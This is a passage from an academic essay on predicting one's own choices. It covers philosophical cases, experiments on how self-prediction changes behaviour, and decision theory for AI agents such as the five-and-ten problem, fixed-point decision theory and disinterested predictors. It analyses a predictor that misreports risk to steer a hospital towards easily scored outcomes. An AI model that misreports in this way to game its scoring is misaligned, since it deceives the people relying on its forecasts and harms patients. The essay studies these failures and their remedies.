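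White answers that the reviewer can fully acknowledge this good. She may be unable to intend outright to write the review, but its importance still counts when she decides whether to risk accepting. White's example is a criminal outside a police station who expects to lose his nerve if he goes in to confess. Confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway.

He also denies that the prediction is an evasion. You can believe that what you later say to your mother will be your own choice and responsibility, while recognising that no decision you make now will settle it. This reply seems right as long as a decision now really wouldn't settle it. If a resolution made today would hold, someone who consults her track record instead of making the resolution is evading a decision, as Marušić says.

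On Marušić's view, as Hieronymi (2026) explains it in *Prediction and Decision*, the professor should treat her record as evidence of how difficult the review will be and plan accordingly, for example by booking a week without teaching. But she must not use it to answer the question of whether she will write the review. Hieronymi thinks she may use it for both purposes.

Hieronymi uses cases with favourable predictions to show that predicting your own choices is harmless in itself. Suppose your best friend is certain that you will decide to adopt a child. You trust your friend's judgment, so you are certain too, though you haven't yet reached the decision. You can stay certain while you make up your mind. You may also agree to testify in court because you are confident you will tell the truth when the time comes. The fault in the professor's case is that she expects to do something other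 than what she would now have herself do, which Hieronymi regards as ordinary weakness of will. If a favourable prediction can properly be a reason, the fault can't be simply that she predicts her own behaviour.

The best remedy is for the professor to make herself more likely to meet the deadline, and Hieronymi suggests a side bet. Suppose the professor agrees to forfeit something worth 5 if she misses the deadline, and this raises q from 0.3 to 0.8. Accepting is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, so she should accept. If no such strategy is available, Hieronymi thinks the professor should decline, because merely resolving harder would be irresponsible when other people are relying on her. Marušić's permission to promise against the evidence is least convincing here, since the editor and the author bear most of the harm if she is wrong.

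### Coping with a fault and profiting from it

White allows self-predictions to count but thinks a simple expected-value calculation gives them too much influence. In one example, a friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he decides to reveal it now, when doing so will impress some popular people. This looks like an excuse, even though it is better to gain something from the betrayal if he really will reveal the secret anyway. It would still look like an excuse if he told the secret to cheer somebody up.

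White's solution is an "anti-opportunism constraint". When you settle for second best because you expect to fail, you may count only reasons that wouldn't have counted against the best course. You may count sparing your mother's feelings as a reason to send the email, since it is also a reason to call and be kind. Impressing people is a reason for Pierre to tell the secret, but his duty to his friend outweighs it, and his unreliability doesn't change that. He could, however, tell the secret now to prevent himself from telling it later, when it would do more damage.

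The constraint changes the value of declining. Suppose that only 3 of the 5 points for declining come from the substitute review, and the other 2 come from a concert the professor would miss if she accepted, whether or not she wrote the review. If she were reliable, the concert would not justify declining, because writing the review is worth 10. White therefore leaves out the concert's 2 points even when the professor expects not to write the review, so declining counts for only 3.

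| Credence that she will write (q) | Accepting | Declining, with the concert | Declining, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

If q is 0.4, on the ordinary calculation she may go to the concert, but on White's view she should accept the review. If q is 0.2, White lets her decline for the author's sake. Her self-prediction still matters, but she can no longer use it to get things that a more reliable person would have to give up. This removes much of her incentive to think badly of herself, but not all of it, because she can still get to the concert by convincing herself that q is 0.2, as long as the concert isn't her reason for declining.

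White is less sure about Patty, who is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full pack because she will probably start again and cigarettes are expensive. Saving $10 is compatible with quitting, so the constraint doesn't exclude it. Her plan may still be wrong on expected value alone. If throwing the pack away raises her chance of quitting by one percentage point, and quitting is worth $5,000 to her, she gains $50 on average and risks $10. White is inclined to think she should put supporting her effort to quit ahead of limiting the cost of failure, and not only because of the expected gains.

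### When making a prediction changes what people do

All these calculations assume that the professor can estimate q without changing it. The psychologist Steven Sherman tested that assumption in 1980. In one experiment, callers asked residents of Bloomington, Indiana, to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About 48% predicted they would. When another caller later made the request, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of people who hadn't made one.

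The forecasts were still too optimistic, but making them had reduced the error from 44 percentage points to 17. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". His other experiments involved requests that people thought they would refuse, such as singing the national anthem over the telephone. People who first predicted their response complied less often than people who made no prediction, so predicting a refusal may also make refusing more likely.

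Later results were less dramatic. In 1987, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported that 87% of students who had predicted whether they would vote in the 1984 presidential election voted, compared with 62% of a control group. Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich tried to replicate this in a larger field experiment, published in 2003, and found no increase in turnout. David Nickerson and Todd Rogers then ran an experiment with 287,228 people before a 2008 primary election. Asking people to predict whether they would vote had no significant effect, but helping people plan how they would vote raised turnout by 4.1 percentage points among those reached by phone.

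Two reviews of the wider literature found small average effects. Chantelle Wood and colleagues (2016) combined 116 tests of how asking people about their intentions or likely behaviour affects what they do, and estimated an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Angela Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) considered only randomized trials on health-related behaviour, 41 in all, and estimated an effect of 0.09. They also found signs that journals had favoured positive results. If half of a group would otherwise do something, effects of these sizes would raise the share to about 59% and 54%, respectively.

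For the professor, this matters only if she is close to the threshold. Suppose that when people like her accept reviews without asking themselves whether they will write them, they write 45%. Accepting then seems to be worth 4.5. If asking herself the question has the larger effect, her chance of writing the review rises to about 0.55 and she should accept, but with the smaller effect it rises only to about 0.49 and she should still decline. A plan might help her more than a prediction, as it did the voters, which gives some support to Marušić's advice to use the record in planning.

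The experiments show that asking people to predict their behavior can change it, but they don't isolate the effect of the credence itself. The question may have made people think about their reasons, or made them reluctant to contradict what they had told a caller. Sherman's participants also chose their own predictions. If the callers had persuaded them that only 4% of people agree to collect for charity, more of them might have predicted a refusal and then refused, and the 4% would have looked like an accurate forecast.

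## A robot whose motor follows its own prediction

People can only partly predict or control what they will do. A machine can contain its own source code and work out what that code will do, and an engineer can even wire the machine to make whatever movement it predicts it will make.

### Five dollars or ten

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses a machine that cares only about money and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose it has become certain that it will take the $5. To calculate the news value of taking the $10, it has to divide the probability that it takes the $10 and gets a given payoff by the probability that it takes the $10. Both probabilities are zero, and 0/0 is undefined. If the machine then assigns the $10 option any value below $5, it takes the $5, and its prediction comes true.

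A program that reasons by logical proof can make the same mistake without dividing by anything. Suppose it searches for proofs of what it will get if it takes each bill. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 bill gets it more money, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

1. Suppose S has a proof that the program can find. The program then takes the $5.
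2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the program can prove this about itself.

According to Löb's theorem, if you can prove that a proof of a sentence would make the sentence true, you can prove the sentence. So S has a proof, and a program with enough time will find it and take the $5.

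Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, but "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true only because the program doesn't take the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since the program needs time to find the proof. People can have equally strange thoughts about options they have ruled out. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this does her no harm because she is taking the better bill anyway.

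The program could instead search for proofs about the payoffs, shortest first, and act on the first one it finds. In this simple world it would take the $10. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer as the world gets more complicated, while the correct proof does get longer.

### Defying the proof, or acting at random

One remedy is to have the program, before it compares payoffs, look for a proof that it won't take some option. If it finds one, it immediately takes that option. Provided its logic is sound, it can then never prove that it won't take the $10, because finding the proof would make it take the $10. Researchers call this method "playing chicken with the universe".

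Critics object that the program may still prove something that is correlated with its choice. Suppose it can prove that a perfect predictor forecast that it would take the $5. It can also prove that if it takes the $10, the predictor forecast the $10. Assuming that it takes the $10 then leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. The same two facts prove that it won't take the $10, so a thorough search should trigger the rule, but a program with limited time might find the false payoff first. Even when the rule works, it blocks only one kind of contradiction and doesn't explain how to evaluate an act you aren't going to perform.

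A little uncertainty avoids dividing by zero but may not give a sensible answer. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, a machine is almost certain to turn left, but a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right. The machine can now calculate a value for going right, but that value is low because it assumes damaged circuits. If the machine always goes left for this reason, it makes the same kind of mistake as before.

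The machine can also explore by occasionally taking every option at moments it can't predict. It will then take the $10 sooner or later and learn the result. But an unpredictable act can have a different result from the same act done as a rule. Suppose the machine applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The machine might gain from a single random theft, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but it would lose the job if it had a settled policy of stealing. If it estimates the value of stealing from its random thefts, the estimate will be too high.

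### Choosing among predictions that come true

Fixed-point decision theory starts from the link between predictions and events. Demski sets it out in *FixDT* and gives Garrabrant most of the credit. In this theory, a belief is a function f that takes a probability the agent might settle on and returns the probability that would then be correct. For tomorrow's weather, f returns the same number whatever the agent predicts. For Bob, whose chance of clearing the chasm equalled his confidence, f(x) = x.

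The agent has to satisfy two constraints:

- The epistemic constraint is that its prediction must be a fixed point, so x = f(x).
- The instrumental constraint is that it must pick the fixed point with the highest expected utility.

Bob would therefore be certain of success. To guarantee at least one fixed point, Demski requires f to be continuous, which rules out sudden jumps like the one in Alice's altered promotion case.

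An engineer wires the robot's motor to the robot's prediction about whether the motor will run, so the robot runs the motor by predicting that it will run. It doesn't need a separate list of actions. Suppose the motor runs when the predicted probability x is above one half. To avoid a sudden jump in the chance of running, let that chance be 0 for x up to 0.4, 5x − 2 for x between 0.4 and 0.6, and 1 for x from 0.6 upwards.

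| Prediction (x) | Chance that the motor runs, f(x) | Chance if the robot adopts f(x) as its new prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. Both 0 and 1 attract, because a robot that starts near either one and keeps correcting its prediction moves towards it. The fixed point at 0.5 repels, because the same corrections move the robot away from it. If running the motor is worth 10 and leaving it off is worth 0, the three fixed points are worth 0, 5 and 10, so the robot predicts 1 and the motor runs.

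The traveller looking for cake could end up in Aleppo because she started out expecting to go there. The robot doesn't have this problem, because it compares all the self-consistent predictions before settling on one. Goodhart's law doesn't apply either, because the prediction is still accurate even though the robot chooses it for its result. But all this assumes that the robot knows f.

### Why the robot may never find its best prediction

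The robot can't observe f(x) directly, only whether the motor ran. Demski imagines it learning by mixing several candidate beliefs and giving more weight to those that predict well. This can fail even if one of the candidates is correct.

Suppose the robot has two candidates, the correct f and a rival that halves whatever the robot predicts. If the rival has weight w, the mixture returns

(1 − w) × f(x) + w × x/2.

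With equal weights, the best fixed point of the mixture is 2/3. When the robot predicts 2/3, the motor always runs. This had probability 1 under the correct belief and 1/3 under the rival, so the correct belief gains weight and the robot's prediction rises towards 1.

If the rival starts with a weight of 0.6, the mixture's only fixed point is 0. Both candidates then predict that the motor will stay off, and it does, so neither gains or loses weight. The robot never runs its motor and never observes any evidence that it could.

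Different wiring makes things worse. Suppose that when the robot predicts x, the motor's chance of running is 3x for x up to 1/6, 0.5 for x between 1/6 and 5/6, and 3x − 2 for x above 5/6. A prediction of 1 is still a fixed point and still the best one, but a robot that starts just below 1 now moves away from it by correcting its prediction. If the robot predicts 0.98, the motor runs 94% of the time. If it lowers its prediction to 0.94, the motor runs 82% of the time, and if it lowers it to 0.82, the motor runs half the time.

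With this wiring, giving the rival any weight removes the fixed point at 1. The best remaining fixed point is slightly below 0.5, where the motor runs half the time. The rival predicted about half that rate, so it loses weight, but its weight never reaches zero, so the fixed point at 1 never returns. The robot gets 5 on average when it could have had 10.

Demski concludes that a robot can probably learn the attracting fixed points but not the repelling ones, and describes the argument as a sketch rather than a proof. This conclusion is a problem for the theory because the good fixed points may not be the attracting ones.

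The engineer could wire the motor to run somewhat more often than the robot predicts, so that only the best prediction is a fixed point. Demski takes this idea from active inference, a theory in which an agent moves by expecting to move, and its expectations are biased towards success. But the wiring then has to depend on which outcome is better, so the motor might as well make the decision itself.

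Another possibility is to bias the predictions. *FixDT* illustrates this with a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. Each week there are about 5% more runs than the network forecast, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, and the number of runs keeps rising. To stop this, the executives tell them to cut every forecast by 10%. This may work for a while, but viewers who notice will add the 10% back. Goodhart's law does apply to the network, because once it uses its forecasts to prevent bank runs, they are no longer its best estimates of how many there will be.

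### Forecasts that nobody tests

The rival belief persisted because it kept the robot from taking the one action that would have disproved it. A similar problem arises whenever someone uses forecasts about several options to choose between them. In a futarchy, a proposed form of government that uses betting markets to choose policies, a rich opponent of a policy could bet heavily that it would turn out badly. The government would then reject the policy, cancel the bets and return the money.

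An adviser who cares only about accuracy can have a reason to do this too. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2025) gives the example of a predictor that tells a hospital how likely its patients are to die. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% with ordinary care and 20% with extra care. If the predictor reports both figures honestly, the hospital gives extra care, and the predictor's expected Brier penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it reports that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital gives ordinary care, and the penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The predictor does better by lying because outcomes under ordinary care are easier to predict, and the hospital never gives these patients the extra care that would test the false prediction.

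Hudson's remedy is to use two predictors and score each by how much more accurate it is than the other. A predictor no longer gains by steering the hospital towards an easy case, because that makes both predictors more accurate. For each treatment, the hospital uses the more optimistic prediction, and it then gives the treatment that looks best. If one predictor gives extra care a 95% risk and the other gives it a 20% risk, the hospital gives extra care. If the true risk is 20%, the honest predictor's expected penalty is 0.16 and the other's is about 0.72. When a predictor is too optimistic about a treatment, the hospital gives that treatment and the predictor loses points.

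Hudson proves that the decision-maker always takes the best action in equilibrium, assuming that both predictors know the true probabilities. If they share a mistaken belief that extra care is dangerous, the hospital will still never discover the mistake.

### Promises in place of forecasts

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids forecasts about untaken options. It begins with a choice between a sure payment of 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program picks the sure payment and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew what its program would do would prefer the option it wasn't going to take. So no agent can know all the values and always choose the best option.

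Their theory concerns an agent that faces a long series of decisions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent is rational if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates aren't higher on average than the rewards it gets.
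- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have followed its recommendation often enough to show that it breaks its promises. The total shortfall in those tests has to grow without limit.

The $5 bill counts as 0.5 and the $10 bill as 1. One hypothesis always recommends the $10 and promises 1. The agent receives 1 every time it tests this hypothesis, so it can estimate less than 1 only a limited number of times. After that its estimates have to be 1, and since they can't be too high on average, it has to take the $10 almost every time. A spurious belief that the $10 is worthless can't interfere, because a hypothesis can make promises only about the option it recommends. To keep the agent taking the $5, a hypothesis would have to promise more than 0.5 for it, and it would fail every test.

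The same reasoning leads the agent to take the sure 0.5 in the other problem. If a hypothesis predicts 1 for the alternative, the agent gets 0 every time it tests that prediction.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a computer can run such an agent by holding an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it predicts, limited by the money it has. The winner determines the choice, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so even one with little money eventually gets another test.

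Most theories of learning use regret to measure how well an agent does. Regret is the difference between the reward the agent got and the reward another option would have given. In the problem with the sure 0.5, whichever option the agent took, the other would have given 0.5 more. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore leave the rewards of untaken options undefined. Their agents learn to open one door in Newcomb's Problem, as evidential decision theorists do.

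This seems the best available answer to the five-and-ten problem, but it guarantees good choices only in the long run, so the agent may take the $5 many times first. It also counts only the reward in the current round, which leaves out the reputation the security guard would build over time. Demski thinks it may be the best remedy for untaken options, but has no specific proposal for combining it with fixed-point decision theory.

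### Learning when the rewards depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by rewarding it for what it does. Standard methods assume that the reward depends on the action and the situation, not on how likely the machine was to take that action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens without this assumption. In one of its examples, a self-driving car tries driving cautiously on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days those are, and caution prevents accidents. But if that model of car becomes known for its caution, people cut in front of it, and caution becomes slower and less safe than it was in the trial.

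They considered machines that estimate the reward from each action and usually take the action with the highest estimate. A machine's policy is the probability that it takes each action. The estimates come from rewards received under the current policy, so they work much like causal utilities, with the policy in place of the self-prediction.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's Problem, a machine that takes one box with probability p earns 10p on average when it takes one box and 10p + 5 when it takes both. Taking both always looks better by 5, so the machine learns to do that and earns 5. It would have earned 10 by always taking one box. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy a machine of this kind settles on must be ratifiable.

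The machine may not settle on a policy. In a lopsided version of Death in Damascus, surviving is worth 10, meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, and meeting him in Damascus is worth 0. Death knows the machine's probabilities but not its final choice. If the machine goes to Aleppo with probability a, going to Aleppo is worth 10 − 5a on average and going to Damascus is worth 10a. These are equal when a is 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and the best one, worth about 6.67. A machine that always takes the action with the higher estimate, apart from rare exploration, can't hold that mixture and keeps switching cities. In simulations, a machine that chose more randomly at first and became less random slowly enough reliably settled on it.

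Even that gradual method fails in what Bell and colleagues call the Repellor Problem. The problem has three actions, and the only ratifiable policy is to take each with equal probability. Whenever the machine gets close to this policy, the rewards push it away, as happened to the robot with a repelling fixed point.

An obvious alternative is to score whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that does this. In their Newcomb's Problem, one box holds $1 and the other holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the $1. If the predictor has accuracy r and the agent takes one box with probability p, the policy is worth

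11 − 10r + (20r − 11)p.

The expected payoff rises with p whenever the accuracy r is above 0.55. At 90% accuracy, always taking one box is worth 9 and always taking both is worth 2. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested.

But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The method named in their title guards against the worst case when some facts are unknown, but none were unknown here. The agent did well because it compared policies, and the experiment doesn't show that it could have discovered how the rewards depended on its policy.

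Other environments require a machine to predict what it would do in situations it has never been in. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that simulates the machine to find out what it would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. The machine gets a reward of 1 if it does the same thing now and -1 if it doesn't, so it is rewarded for ignoring rewards. If it works this out and ignores rewards in order to earn more, it isn't clear whether it is really ignoring them.

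### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The robot with the motor chose its predictions based on what they would cause. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want a predictor that never does this. They would train it on a fixed set of data to give the probabilities the evidence supports, without rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. The paper presents requirements and a mathematical argument for safety, not a working system.

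One of their examples shows why accuracy isn't enough. A number moves up or down one step at a time, and its chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is therefore self-consistent. A predictor could steer the number towards 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and all its forecasts would still be accurate.

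Bengio and colleagues require the training to treat futures alike if they were equally likely to begin with. In the example, up and down are mirror images, so an ideal predictor that gives a 75% chance of a rise at 5 must give a 25% chance of a rise at −5. It therefore can't push the number towards 10 from both 5 and −5. They acknowledge that the requirement doesn't rule out pushing the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

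They use separate software to choose which self-consistent forecast to publish. The software uses the predictor to work out what would happen if a given forecast were published, and looks for one that would still be correct. If there are several, it chooses by criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. The two constraints are much the same as in fixed-point decision theory, but here the predictor is responsible only for accuracy, and the preference for one outcome over another is explicit.

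If no forecast is self-consistent, they suggest that the software could publish the one that comes closest. This could go badly at Hudson's hospital. Suppose the hospital asks for a single forecast and gives extra care only if the predicted risk of death is above 70%. The actual risk is 20% with extra care and 90% with ordinary care, so no forecast is self-consistent. The closest is exactly 70%, which is wrong by 20 points, while any higher forecast is wrong by more than 50. But if the software publishes 70%, the patients get ordinary care and nine in ten of them die.

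The design also includes a guardrail that withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much, compared with withholding it. If the hospital gives ordinary care when it has no forecast, the guardrail wouldn't withhold the 70% forecast. The hospital should instead ask for the risk under each kind of care. Hudson's single predictor lied about extra care, but a predictor with no stake in the answer would have no reason to. It would still need evidence for the 20% figure, and a hospital that has stopped giving extra care no longer produces any.
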